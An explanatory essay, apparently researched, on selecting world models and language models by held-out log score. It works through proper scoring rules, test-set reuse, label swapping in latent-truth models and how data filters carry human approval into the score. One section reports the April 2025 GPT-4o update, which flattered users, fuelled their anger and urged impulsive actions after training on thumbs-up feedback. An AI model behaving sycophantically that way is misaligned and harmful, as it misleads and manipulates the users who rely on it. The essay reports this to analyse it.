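# Held-out log-likelihood as a way to select world models without human approval

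## What the log score measures and what it means to select without approval

Held-out log-likelihood measures how well a probabilistic model predicts data that its builders kept out of training. They fit the model on one dataset, run it on another, and add up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to what the second dataset contains. Meteorologists can grade rain forecasts this way, statisticians use it to compare models, and developers of large language models track a version of it throughout training. The score can be computed without anyone approving of the model's answers or even reading them, which makes it attractive to people who worry that a system tuned to please its users will end up flattering them. A higher score does not by itself show that a model is more accurate about what is true, and this is hard to establish when the data consist of people's claims and the people disagree.

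A world model here is a probability distribution over observations, such as barometer readings, video frames or the words of a web page. Modellers often include variables that nobody observes, such as the state of the atmosphere behind a set of pressure readings, because they make the observations easier to predict. A language model is a world model whose observations are tokens, the words and word fragments that make up a text.

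### Scoring one sentence by hand

If a model gave probability p(x) to an observation x and x then occurred, the model's log score is log p(x). The log loss is −log p(x), so lower is better. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is 1 bit for an event the model gave probability 1/2, and 10 bits for an event it gave probability 1/1024.

Take the sentence "The ice melted." and suppose that a model splits it into four tokens, with these (invented) probabilities:

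| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 |
| ice | 1/64 | 6 |
| melted | 1/4 | 2 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 |

The product of the four probabilities is 1/4096, and the losses add up to 12 bits, which is the log loss of the whole sentence. The average is 3 bits per token. Perplexity is 2 raised to that average, or 2³ = 8, which is the same perplexity as assigning equal probability to eight possible tokens at each step.

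Perplexity depends on how the software splits the text into tokens. Suppose a second model treats "melted." with its full stop as a single token and also gives the sentence a probability of 1/4096. Its 12 bits are spread over three tokens, so it averages 4 bits per token and has a perplexity of 16. This differs from the first model's perplexity, even though both models predicted the sentence equally well. Bits per byte removes the discrepancy by dividing the total loss by the length of the raw text in bytes. The sentence is 15 bytes long, including spaces and the full stop, so both models score 0.8. Smith (2012), in *Adversarial Evaluation for Models of Natural Language*, states that two perplexities are comparable only if both models define probabilities over exactly the same set of possible events. He also notes that a model has infinite perplexity if it gives probability zero to something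 that then occurs, however well it predicts the rest of the text.

Smith writes that the practice of comparing models by their likelihood on test data came from speech recognition, and that researchers there mostly gave it up in the 1990s, when they found that lower perplexity did not correlate with fewer wrongly recognised words. They had already seen that predicting text well differs from doing another task well, and their task was much more modest than telling truth from falsehood.

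### Why a forecaster does best by reporting the source's own distribution

The case for the log score rests on a short piece of algebra. Call the process that produces the data the source, and let q(x) be the probability with which it produces x. A model p then has an average log loss of −Σ q(x) log p(x). Adding and subtracting Σ q(x) log q(x) splits this into two parts:

−Σ q(x) log p(x) = −Σ q(x) log q(x) + Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)]

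The first term on the right is the entropy of the source, H(q), which measures how unpredictable the data are and does not depend on p. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from source to model, KL(q‖p), which is the extra loss from using p when the data follow q.

This extra loss is never negative. For natural logarithms, log t ≤ t − 1 for all t > 0, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = p(x)/q(x) and averaging over the source gives Σ q(x) log [p(x)/q(x)] ≤ Σ p(x) − Σ q(x), where the sums run over the outcomes that the source can produce. The right-hand side is at most zero because, over those outcomes, q sums to one and p sums to at most one. The left-hand side is −KL(q‖p). Equality requires p(x) = q(x) everywhere, so only reporting the source's own distribution minimizes expected log loss.

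A scoring rule with this property is strictly proper. If the true distribution ties with others for the best expected score, the rule is only proper. The standard treatment is Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), a technical report better known in its 2007 journal version. They trace the idea to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses calculus to get the same result for a yes-or-no event. If the event has probability a, the expected score of a report r is a log r + (1 − a) log(1 − r), which is strictly concave in r and peaks at r = a.

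Suppose that it rains on 70% of days of a certain kind. A forecaster who says 70% has an expected log loss of 0.881 bits a day, which is the entropy. Saying 90% raises the loss to 1.103 bits and saying 50% raises it to exactly 1 bit, so overconfidence and underconfidence both worsen the score. If the score were instead the probability given to whatever happened, the expected score for reporting a probability r of rain would be 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r). This rises all the way to r = 1, so a forecaster who believes 70% would do best by reporting 100%.

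Gneiting and Raftery show that the danger arises in practice. They took 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest from the first half of 2000, each built from five runs of a weather model. The five runs agreed with each other too closely. The typical error was about 1.55 times the typical spread, so the forecasts needed widening. Gneiting and Raftery then used each scoring rule to choose a factor by which to multiply the spread. The log score was best at a factor of 2.41. The rule that uses the probability density itself as the score was best at 0.05, which would have shrunk an already overconfident forecast to a twentieth of its width.

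In the same experiment, however, the best factor ranged from 1.62 to 2.41 across the four proper scores tested. Proper scores are guaranteed to rank the same candidate first only if the candidates include the true distribution. When every candidate is wrong in some way, as is normal for world models, the choice of score influences which one is selected. The log score selects the candidate with the smallest KL divergence.

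The log score depends only on the probability the model gave to the event that occurred, not on how it spread the remaining probability. This property is called locality. Gneiting and Raftery report José Bernardo's 1979 result that, under regularity conditions, every proper local score is a log score, up to a positive multiplier and a term that does not depend on the forecast. Bernardo thought locality was right for judging scientists' conclusions. Atmospheric scientists have disagreed, because a forecast of 19 degrees seems better than one of 5 when the thermometer reads 20. For text, locality means that a model gets no credit for having expected a paraphrase.

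Entropy is the same for every model on the same data, so the difference between two models' expected losses is the difference between their KL divergences. This doesn't hold when the models are scored on different data, because the entropy may differ. Gneiting and Raftery warn against comparing forecasters who worked in different places or seasons, since some weather is easier to predict. Nobody knows the exact entropy of human writing, so a loss of 0.8 bits per byte is not enough to determine how far a language model is from the source of the text.

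### Next-token loss as a running forecast

A language model never states the probability of a whole document in one go. It gives a probability for the next token, receives the actual one, and moves on. The chain rule of probability makes the two descriptions equivalent:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, as in the table above. The log loss of a whole text is therefore the sum of the log losses of its tokens. This sum is the next-token loss that developers minimise in pretraining, the first and longest phase of a language model's training. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) describes training by negative log-likelihood as a special case of training with a strictly proper scoring rule, where the rule is the logarithmic score.

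The statistician Philip Dawid built a theory of model assessment on this running forecast long before such models existed. He called it prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential", and its founding paper is Dawid (1984), *Present Position and Potential Developments*. His later lecture slides set out the procedure. The forecaster observes the first i data points, forecasts the next, sees what it is, and repeats. At the end, the assessor compares the forecasts with the outcomes. The one strict rule is "no peeping", which means that each forecast must precede its outcome. Dawid's *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis* shows that with the log score, the accumulated loss is exactly the negative log-likelihood of the full sequence, and the difference between two systems' losses is their log-likelihood ratio.

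Dawid uses this to interpret likelihood without requiring any of the competing models to be true, whereas the textbook use assumes that some member of a family of models generated the data. In the prequential reading, an assessor can judge a forecasting system by comparing its forecasts with the outcomes, even if the system is a black box built on an implausible theory. When no member of the family generated the data, the maximum-likelihood fit still approaches the member with the smallest total KL divergence from the true predictive distributions.

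Gneiting and Raftery connect this to Bayesian model comparison. The Bayes factor of two models is the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the data, so for fully specified models its logarithm is the difference between their log scores. If the models have unknown parameters, each one's probability for the data is an average over parameter values. Dawid showed in 1984 that this average can be written as a product of one-step forecasts, each using only the earlier data. A model with too many parameters therefore gains no automatic advantage, because it has to predict each observation before it can adjust to it.

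Predicting a test document with a trained language model differs slightly from Dawid's scheme, because the model's weights are fixed and it adapts only through the text already in its context. Training is closer to the scheme when the model passes over its corpus once, because it then predicts each batch of text before it is updated on that batch.

### Choosing a model on data it has not seen

To select a model by held-out score, a developer trains several candidates, computes the average log loss of each on the same reserved data, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. This average estimates the expected loss in the decomposition above, but the estimate is sound only if the model was fixed without using the reserved data. For example, a lookup table that gives probability 1 to each stored text, given its opening words, has almost zero loss on its training data but infinite loss on the first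 new sentence. *Prequential Analysis*, a tutorial abstract, uses "substitution bias" to mean the optimism that results when an observation contributes to its own forecast.

For text, the condition commonly fails because of leakage, which means that the training data contains information the test was meant to withhold. For example, the training corpus may include three other websites that carry a test article. The loss on that article then reflects recall, and the algebra about unseen data no longer describes what the developer measured.

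Using a test set too often also spoils it, though more slowly. The damage depends greatly on whether all the candidates were fixed before anyone looked at a result. For candidates fixed in advance, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, gives a bound on the error in the estimates that grows like √(log k / n), where k is the number of models and n is the number of test items. The bound assumes a measure with a limited range, such as an error rate, so it applies to log loss only if the predicted probabilities have a floor. Going from a thousand candidates to a million makes the bound only about 1.4 times larger.

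Developers, however, look at a result, change something and test again. The error can then grow like √(k/n), with k in place of the log k in the earlier bound, and the same textbook describes the guarantee as vacuous once k reaches n. For example, if the test answers are n fair coin flips, no predictor can have a true accuracy above one half. An analyst submits k random guessers, reverses those that scored below half, and combines them all by majority vote. The vote beats one half on the test set by an amount of order √(k/n), but its accuracy on fresh coin flips is one half. The analyst needs only the scores to do this and never sees the test answers.

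*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) reports an experiment that produced the effect. An analyst used the held-out data to find which individual attributes correlated with the label, then used it again to check the classifier built from them. Cross-validation and the bootstrap, two standard ways of reusing data, do not help because they would also use the same data for both steps. The paper proposes a mechanism that answers the analyst's queries about the held-out data and limits how much each answer reveals. Before that, the only known safe method was to collect a fresh held-out set every time.

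Reusing test sets has done less damage in practice than the theory allows. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two widely used collections of labelled images, absolute scores generally fell, but newer models that had done better on the old sets also did better on the new ones, as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) recounts. A study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, in which entrants submit repeatedly to a public leaderboard, found little severe overfitting, according to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026). Part of the explanation may be that models trained for the same benchmark make very similar predictions, which leaves less test-set noise to exploit. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) repeats this argument and also remarks that tuning directly on test sets is common. Another explanation is that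 a leaderboard has to track only the best result so far, not every submission. This evidence is reassuring about rankings, but it comes mostly from classification accuracy and applies to small differences in log loss on text only by analogy. People keep writing new text, so a developer who suspects that a test set has been overused can usually get another.

### In what sense nobody's approval is involved

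A criterion is approval-free if its value does not depend on whether a person, or a model standing in for a person, likes the answer. Held-out log score meets this definition because, once the held-out data and the model exist, the score follows by arithmetic. Dawid holds as a principle that the assessment of a forecasting system should depend only on the forecasts it made and on what happened. The log score is also local, meaning that at each step it depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

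Selection by user ratings instead maximises the rater's reaction. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) see this as a pressure towards outputs that steer people. Their Scientist AI proposal therefore uses only metrics on a fixed dataset to choose which saved version of a model to keep. Expert labels are an intermediate case. Smith observes that a model that matches them has reproduced what particular annotators, with particular training and limited time, would have produced.

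Selecting without human approval means selecting a model without people judging its answers. People still write the text and choose which text goes into the test. A developer who dislikes the top-scoring model's politics can also release the runner-up instead, but that is no longer selection by held-out score.

### The probability of a claim and the probability of its truth

In the rain example, the forecaster predicted rain and was scored on whether it rained. A model that predicts text about a contested question is scored on what people wrote, even when the question has a true answer. Suppose that 70% of the writers who discuss whether *Tyrannosaurus* was warm-blooded say yes. By the same arithmetic as before, the best probability for a "yes" at that point in a text is 0.7. But 0.7 is the probability that a writer asserts the claim, whether or not it is true. A palaeontologist could put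 the probability that the animal was warm-blooded at 0.95 or at 0.2 and still agree that 0.7 is the right forecast for the next word.

The dataset that Bengio and colleagues propose would record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The record is true because the society did state this, even though the claim itself is false. Ordinary training text doesn't explicitly separate a claim from the fact that someone made it, and a language model lowers its loss by assigning high probability to the claim in the places where people write it.

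The relation between the two probabilities is easy to write down. Let c be a claim, and introduce a latent truth variable, an unobserved variable that stands for whether c is true. Then

P(a writer asserts c) = P(asserts c | c true) · P(c true) + P(asserts c | c false) · P(c false)

The log score on the writers' answers measures the left side, the probability that people assert c. Because the score is proper, the best report of that probability is the actual frequency. The right side has three quantities that can vary: the probability that c is true, the rate at which people assert c if it is true, and the rate at which they assert it if it is false. Many combinations of these give the same left side. This causes little trouble on uncontested matters, where nearly everyone asserts c when it is true and almost nobody does when it is false, so the probability that people assert c is close to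 the probability that c is true. The two probabilities diverge as writers' reasons for asserting c have less to do with whether it is true.

Whether a claim is true can still affect other parts of the data. If *Tyrannosaurus* was warm-blooded, certain measurements of its bones are more probable, and so are sentences that report them. A model that represents this fact correctly may predict those sentences better and so get a better log score. The size of this advantage depends on how much of the held-out text would have been different if the claim had been false.

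## A calculated example: three world models with equal scores and different answers

Suppose that seven of ten writers say *Tyrannosaurus* was warm-blooded and three say it was not. These numbers and the three world models below are invented. All three models give the ten answers exactly the same probability, so their log scores are equal. But they put the probability that the animal really was warm-blooded at 0.996, 0.004 and 0.5.

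Each writer is right 80% of the time in model A and 20% of the time in model B. In both models, the writers' answers are independent of one another once the truth is fixed. In model C, the truth has no effect on what anyone writes. A shared fashion favours yes or no with equal probability, and each writer independently follows it 80% of the time. In all three models, the claim has a prior probability of 0.5 of being true.

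### Computing the scores

If the claim is true, model A gives the ten answers a probability of 0.8⁷ × 0.2³ = 0.0016777. If it is false, the probability is 0.2⁷ × 0.8³ = 0.0000066. Each case has a prior of 0.5, so the model's overall probability for the answers is the average of the two, 0.00084214. The natural logarithm of this is −7.08, which gives a score of −7.08 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

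Bayes' rule gives the probability that the claim is true. Under model A, each yes multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each no divides them by 4. There are four more yeses than noes, so the final odds are 4⁴ = 256 to 1, a probability of 0.996.

Model B swaps the two products, so the larger one now belongs to the case in which the claim is false. The average is still 0.00084214, but the odds are 256 to 1 against the claim. In model C, the two products belong to a fashion for answering yes and a fashion for answering no. The answers make it almost certain that the fashion favours yes, but they don't change the probability of the claim.

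| Model | Log-likelihood of the ten answers | Probability that the claim is true | Log loss if it proves true | Log loss if it proves false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: writers right 80% of the time | −7.08 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 5.55 |
| B: writers right 20% of the time | −7.08 | 0.004 | 5.55 | 0.004 |
| C: writers follow a fashion | −7.08 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

### More assertions and one resolved claim

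The tie does not depend on the sample being small. For any sequence of n answers with k yeses, all three models give the probability

½ · 0.8ᵏ · 0.2ⁿ⁻ᵏ + ½ · 0.2ᵏ · 0.8ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Models are observationally equivalent for a kind of data if they give the same probability to every dataset of that kind. These three are equivalent for assertions. After the ten answers, for example, each predicts that an eleventh writer will say yes with probability 0.798. If a hundred writers answer and seventy say yes, model A gives odds of 4⁴⁰ to 1, or about 10²⁴ to 1, in favour of the claim. Model B gives the same odds against it, and model C still gives it a probability of 0.5. The extra answers move the models' conclusions further apart, but their scores stay equal. Answers about other claims don't separate the scores either, because the same formula applies to each claim.

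Instead of choosing one model, a developer might average the three with equal weights. The average probability that the claim is true is then (0.996 + 0.004 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5, the same as before anyone wrote anything.

Now suppose a new measurement shows that the animal was warm-blooded. The log losses on that outcome are 0.004 for model A, 5.55 for model B and 0.69 for model C. This favours model A over model B by 256 to 1, but over model C by only about 2 to 1, since model C gave the outcome a probability of one half. Eight claims like this one, all resolved in the majority's favour, would bring the odds of A over C to about 250 to 1. One resolved claim is still useful to the developer who averages the models, because it changes their weights and raises the probability of the next claim with seven yeses and three noes from 0.5 to 0.83. Forecasting systems scored on settled questions routinely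 get this kind of evidence.

### Label swapping in the Dawid–Skene model

Models A and B are simple cases of a model from medical statistics. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often individual observers make mistakes when compiling patient records, in cases where the patient's true response is not available. Dawid is the same statistician who developed prequential assessment. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, write the model out in modern notation. Each item has an unobserved true class, and each rater has a table of probabilities for giving each answer when the true class is k. The probability of all the answers to one item is

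Σₖ πₖ · Πⱼ θⱼ(k, yⱼ)

where πₖ is the share of items whose true class is k, and θⱼ(k, yⱼ) is the probability that rater j gives the answer yⱼ to an item of that class.

The formula sums over the possible true classes, and the order of the terms does not affect the sum. Exchanging the names "true" and "false" throughout, in the shares and in every rater's table, therefore leaves the probability of any set of answers unchanged. This exchange, which statisticians call label swapping, turns model A into model B. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) notes that a model with r hidden classes has at least r! equivalent versions for this reason, and that knowing the parameters up to such a relabelling is largely enough for practical use. That is reasonable when an analyst will name the classes after looking at them, but not when the question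 is whether a claim is true, because swapping the names reverses the answer.

Analysts break the symmetry by adding an assumption. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation*, list three common versions for yes-or-no questions: every source is right at least half the time, the sources are right at least half the time on average, or one particular source is right at least half the time. The third version is surprisingly weak. Knowing that a single source beats chance fixes the labels for all the others, because their agreement or disagreement with that source shows whether they tend to be right or wrong.

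The software that Pullin and colleagues describe makes a similar assumption through its prior. For a question with two possible answers, the default prior is equivalent to having already seen each rater judge eight items of each class and get 4.8 of each eight right. This weak assumption that raters do better than a coin flip is enough to favour model A over model B, although the ratings themselves favour neither. Knowing the base rate can also break the tie. If 90% of the claims in a collection are true, model A predicts a yes 74% of the time and model B only 26%, so the assertions distinguish them. But this requires knowing how many of the claims are true, which is most of what the exercise was meant to find out.

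It is sensible to assume that sources beat chance on most of what people write about. Most statements about the capital of France, for example, are correct. The assumption is less safe for contested questions, and sources that are reliable on average may do worse than chance on a particular class of claims. TruthfulQA shows that such classes are easy to find. It contains questions about urban legends and common misunderstandings for which the most frequent answer on the internet is wrong. A model that assumed its sources beat chance would get these questions wrong, and more sources would make it more confident in the wrong answers.

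Measurements can also fix the labels. Suppose the held-out data also include a reading from an instrument known to be right 90% of the time, and the reading supports the claim. Given the ten earlier answers, model A assigns this reading a probability of 0.90, model B 0.10 and model C 0.5. Their losses on it are 0.11, 2.27 and 0.69 nats. This works only if the instrument's accuracy is known independently of the writers. Otherwise, the reading is just an eleventh assertion, and the labels can swap again. The method also fails for claims that nobody can measure, and it weakens when the held-out text contains only people's selective reports of readings. The Scientist AI proposal relies on a related assumption, that facts explain assertions best.

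### Sources that share their mistakes

The writers in model C are unreliable for a different reason than those in model B, and ruling out worse-than-chance sources only partly deals with model C. Let m be the probability that the fashion agrees with the truth. Model A has m = 1, model B has m = 0 and model C has m = 0.5. Every value of m from 0 to 1 gives the ten answers the same log-likelihood of −7.08.

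If m = 0.6, each writer is right 56% of the time, which is better than chance. But the ten answers raise the probability of the claim only to 0.599, and no number of further answers can take it above 0.6, because the answers show the fashion almost conclusively but the fashion is weak evidence about the truth. Beating chance is therefore not enough to reach model A's 0.996. The modeller must also assume that the writers err independently given the truth. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies this as the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene model, which it describes as a simplified version of reality that has still proved very useful.

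Epidemiologists have often seen the assumption fail, because they use the same mathematics to judge diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, study tests for schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. One sign of infection is blood in the urine, which can have other causes. A patient who has blood in the urine for another reason may test positive on two tests that work in similar ways, and their agreement is then weak evidence of worms. Similarly, writers who all rely on the same mistaken textbook will tend to agree on its errors.

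Such errors can be hard to detect from how well a model fits. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, show that estimates of test accuracy and disease prevalence can be biased if the model misdescribes how the tests depend on each other. With few tests, comparing likelihoods may not reveal which description is right. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* describes how the field began by assuming independence and later developed several ways to model the correlations.

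Koukounari and colleagues fitted three models with different dependence structures to five test results from each of 220 adults in Ghana. The models scored 12.79, 13.23 and 12.42 on a standard measure of misfit, too close to justify choosing one over the others. They also agreed on the prevalence, at 15% or 16%, but agreement did not guarantee accuracy in the simulations that followed. When 8% of a simulated population of 250 had the disease and the tests shared errors, the average bias in a test's estimated sensitivity (the share of infected people it detects) ranged from −0.4 to 0.2. The prevalence estimate was 12.3% in one run and 37.5% in another.

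These simulated models were only nearly tied, unlike models A, B and C, but the remedy was the same. Koukounari and colleagues report that knowing the true status of even 20% of the people could "drastically improve estimation", although biases of up to 0.1 in sensitivity remained in the small samples. Lacking verified cases harmed the estimates far more than fitting the wrong one of the three models. This is encouraging for calibrating a world model on a modest number of resolved claims, but the verified people in the simulation came from the same population as everyone else. Resolved claims are probably easier than unresolved ones, and the sources may be more reliable about them.

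### Text written by people who disagree

A language model's training text contains more than yes-or-no answers, and it usually includes clues about who is writing. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) treats a text corpus as the product of many agents. Each agent has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and writes accordingly. The model is trained only on the resulting text, without access to the beliefs behind it.

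Andreas illustrates this with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article consists of ten propositions by a single author. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles without author labels. When he sampled new articles from the network, 31% were consistent with the first kind of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with authors who believed everything. A linear classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state after five propositions. When he set the initial state to the average for the first kind of author, the network generated that author's propositions 89% of the time.

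A model of this encyclopedia has to infer who is writing an article to predict the rest of it well. It doesn't need to infer which authors' beliefs are true, and the training data doesn't contain the information to do so. Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect a model trained on text by authors with incompatible beliefs to hold, as a whole, any belief about a given proposition.

Suppose that 70% of writers assert a falsehood and 30% assert the truth. A model that predicts these assertions at their actual frequencies has an expected loss of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61 nats per assertion. A model that puts 0.95 on the true statement has an expected loss of −0.7 ln 0.05 − 0.3 ln 0.95 = 2.11 nats. The model that repeats the falsehood as often as writers do therefore gets a much better log score at these points in the text.

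A model can lower its expected loss below 0.61 nats by using clues about the writer. If half the texts come from a group in which 50% assert the falsehood and half from a group in which 90% do, a model that can tell the groups apart has an expected loss of 0.51 nats. The whole gain comes from knowing which group is writing, and it would be the same if the majority were right.

The usual reply is that a model could represent the disputed fact correctly and still give the majority's words a probability of 0.7, like the palaeontologist forecasting the next word about *Tyrannosaurus*. This is correct, so a low loss on the assertions alone is not evidence either way about whether a model represents the truth. Representing it neither improves nor worsens the model's score on them.

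Andreas discusses some evidence that models represent more than they usually write. On TruthfulQA, a generic prompt produced truthful answers about 38% of the time. A prompt describing the answers as the work of a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions, so the model must already have been able to give better answers than it gave by default. These were language models from 2022 or earlier, and 42% of the answers were still wrong under the best prompt. It is also unclear how far the result extends to contested questions. In most TruthfulQA questions, popular belief differs from informed opinion, so a model can improve by imitating an informed author. If informed authors disagree, imitating one does not determine which of them is right.

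### How little a contested claim weighs in the total

Developers generally compare models by average loss over a large body of text, in which few tokens depend on the answer to a contested question. Suppose one token in 100,000 does, and 70% of writers give the majority verdict at those points. One model gives that verdict a probability of 0.7 and another gives it 0.3. The second model's extra loss at each such token is 0.4 × ln(7/3) = 0.339 nats, or about 3.4 millionths of a nat when averaged over all tokens.

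Training the same model twice produces a much larger difference. Each run starts from random weights and reads its data in a random order, and both depend on a number called the seed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs of a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens, with only the seeds changed. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 nats per token, about 2,400 times the effect of the contested claim. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), changing only the initial weights or only the data order of a 124-million-parameter model shifted its training loss by roughly 0.01 nats on average.

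*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports lower figures from training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three independently sampled pools of a billion tokens each. The standard deviation of held-out loss across the pools ranged from 0.00021 to 0.00318 nats, depending on the batch size. The lowest of these is still about 60 times the effect of the contested claim. But the conclusion depends on how common contested tokens are. If one token in 1,000 depended on such claims and the two models differed on all of them, the effect would be 0.00034 nats, which is above the lowest figure though well below the others.

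This variation reflects real differences between finished models, not error in measuring their loss. If two models were identical except on contested tokens, about 21 of those tokens would usually be enough to tell them apart, and a test set of 2.1 million tokens would contain that many. But real candidates differ everywhere, including in how well they predict punctuation, place names and computer code, and those differences decide which has the lower average loss. The winner's treatment of a contested claim is therefore mostly a by-product of those other differences.

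The model that put 0.95 on the true minority statement lost 1.5 nats more per assertion than the model that matched the frequencies, but only 15 millionths of a nat more per token across the whole text, so selection by average loss would hardly penalise it. Any advantage from more accurately predicting the consequences of the truth, such as reports of bone measurements, shrinks in the same way if the relevant sentences are equally rare. Training, however, adjusts the weights in response to the loss on each contested token, so a model can learn the majority's habits even if the final comparison between models is too coarse to show it.

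A developer can avoid the dilution by scoring contested tokens separately. The difference between 0.7 and 0.3 is then clear, but the model that gives the majority verdict 0.7 still scores best, because that is how often the verdict appears in the test set. With different test texts, the best-scoring probability might have been 0.5 or 0.2.

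## How human approval can enter a likelihood score through the choice of text

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Researchers use the word sycophancy for this tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

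OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how approval entered the training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the clicks had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

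Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed datasets, generally looked good, but none of its deployment tests tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It did not publish an experiment that separates the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

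Held-out log score does not use human approval, so it would not have rewarded the flattery in this way. But the choice of held-out text can depend on what people like.

### What a filter does to the best score

Developers rarely train on the web as it stands. They filter it first, and if they then set aside part of the filtered corpus for testing, the filter affects the test as well as the training. Let q(x) be the probability of drawing document x from the web and a(x) the probability that the filter keeps it. The filtered corpus then has the distribution

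qₐ(x) = q(x) a(x) / Σ q(y) a(y)

where the sum runs over all documents y. The log score is still proper, but the distribution with the best expected score is now qₐ instead of q.

Suppose that 1,000 web pages answer a disputed question, 500 with yes and 500 with no. A filter keeps 60% of the yes pages and 20% of the no pages, leaving 300 and 100. The probability of yes that minimizes expected loss rises from 0.5 to 0.75. On the filtered test set, a model that assigns yes a probability of 0.75 has an expected loss of 0.811 bits per answer, compared with 1 bit for a model that assigns 0.5, the proportion on the unfiltered web. If the filter keeps pages because people like them, the score favours the better-liked answer, even though nobody has judged either model.

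With GPT-4o, by contrast, users rated the model's own answers, so training could raise the reward by making the answers more flattering. People usually vote on web pages before the model exists, and nothing the model writes can change those votes. An approval-free criterion excludes ratings of the model's own answers but not approval that has already shaped the data, and a model can improve its score by imitating whatever earned that approval.

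### WebText, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM

OpenAI selected the text in WebText, the corpus used to train its language model GPT-2, partly by readers' votes. Radford and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to up to December 2017, keeping only links from posts with at least 3 karma (roughly upvotes minus downvotes). After they extracted the text and removed duplicates and Wikipedia pages, about 8 million documents remained. They treated karma as a sign that readers found a link interesting, educational or funny. An upvote doesn't necessarily mean that the reader agreed with the page, and the threshold was low, but pages that Reddit users ignored or disliked were less likely to be included.

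FineWeb-Edu uses a language model's ratings instead of votes. As *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes, its builders started from FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, rate 460,000 random pages for educational quality on a scale from 0 to 5. They then trained a classifier to predict these ratings, picked the version that matched them best on 50,000 reserved pages, and ran it over all of FineWeb. Keeping the pages that scored at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens, less than 9% of the total. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion.

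Meta had tuned its chat model partly on human preferences, so people's approval of chatbot answers may have indirectly influenced the ratings. Under the rating prompt, which *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses for other languages, a page gets points for relevance to education, concepts from school curricula and suitability for teaching, but not for being correct.

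The classifier also responds to style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), researchers rephrased pages to read like Wikipedia, and the scores rose in all 26 subject areas. They also gave the rating instructions to people, who scored the pages an average of 0.77 points lower than a Llama model did. They had picked the pages whose scores changed most on rephrasing, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

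The DCLM filter, described in *DataComp-LM* (2024), is a simple word-based classifier trained on 200,000 positive and 200,000 negative examples. Half of the positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic set of instructions and answers for training chat assistants. The other half came from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, where the builders paired each question with the answer that had the most karma, a score based on users' votes. The negative examples were random web pages. The filter keeps the pages that most resemble the positive examples. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes those examples as mostly instructions and questions with answers, unlike the prose of books and encyclopedias. According to *Predictive Data Selection* (2025), the features that raise a page's score most include "Answer:",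 "assistant.", "ELI5" (the forum's abbreviation), "AI" and "Edit:", which Reddit users write when they amend a post.

These filters are useful. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu needed almost ten times fewer tokens to match one trained on another corpus, Matrix. Pages that readers upvote or a chat model rates highly may well be more accurate than average. But votes and ratings don't measure accuracy directly, and on a contested question they may favour the more popular or better-presented answer.

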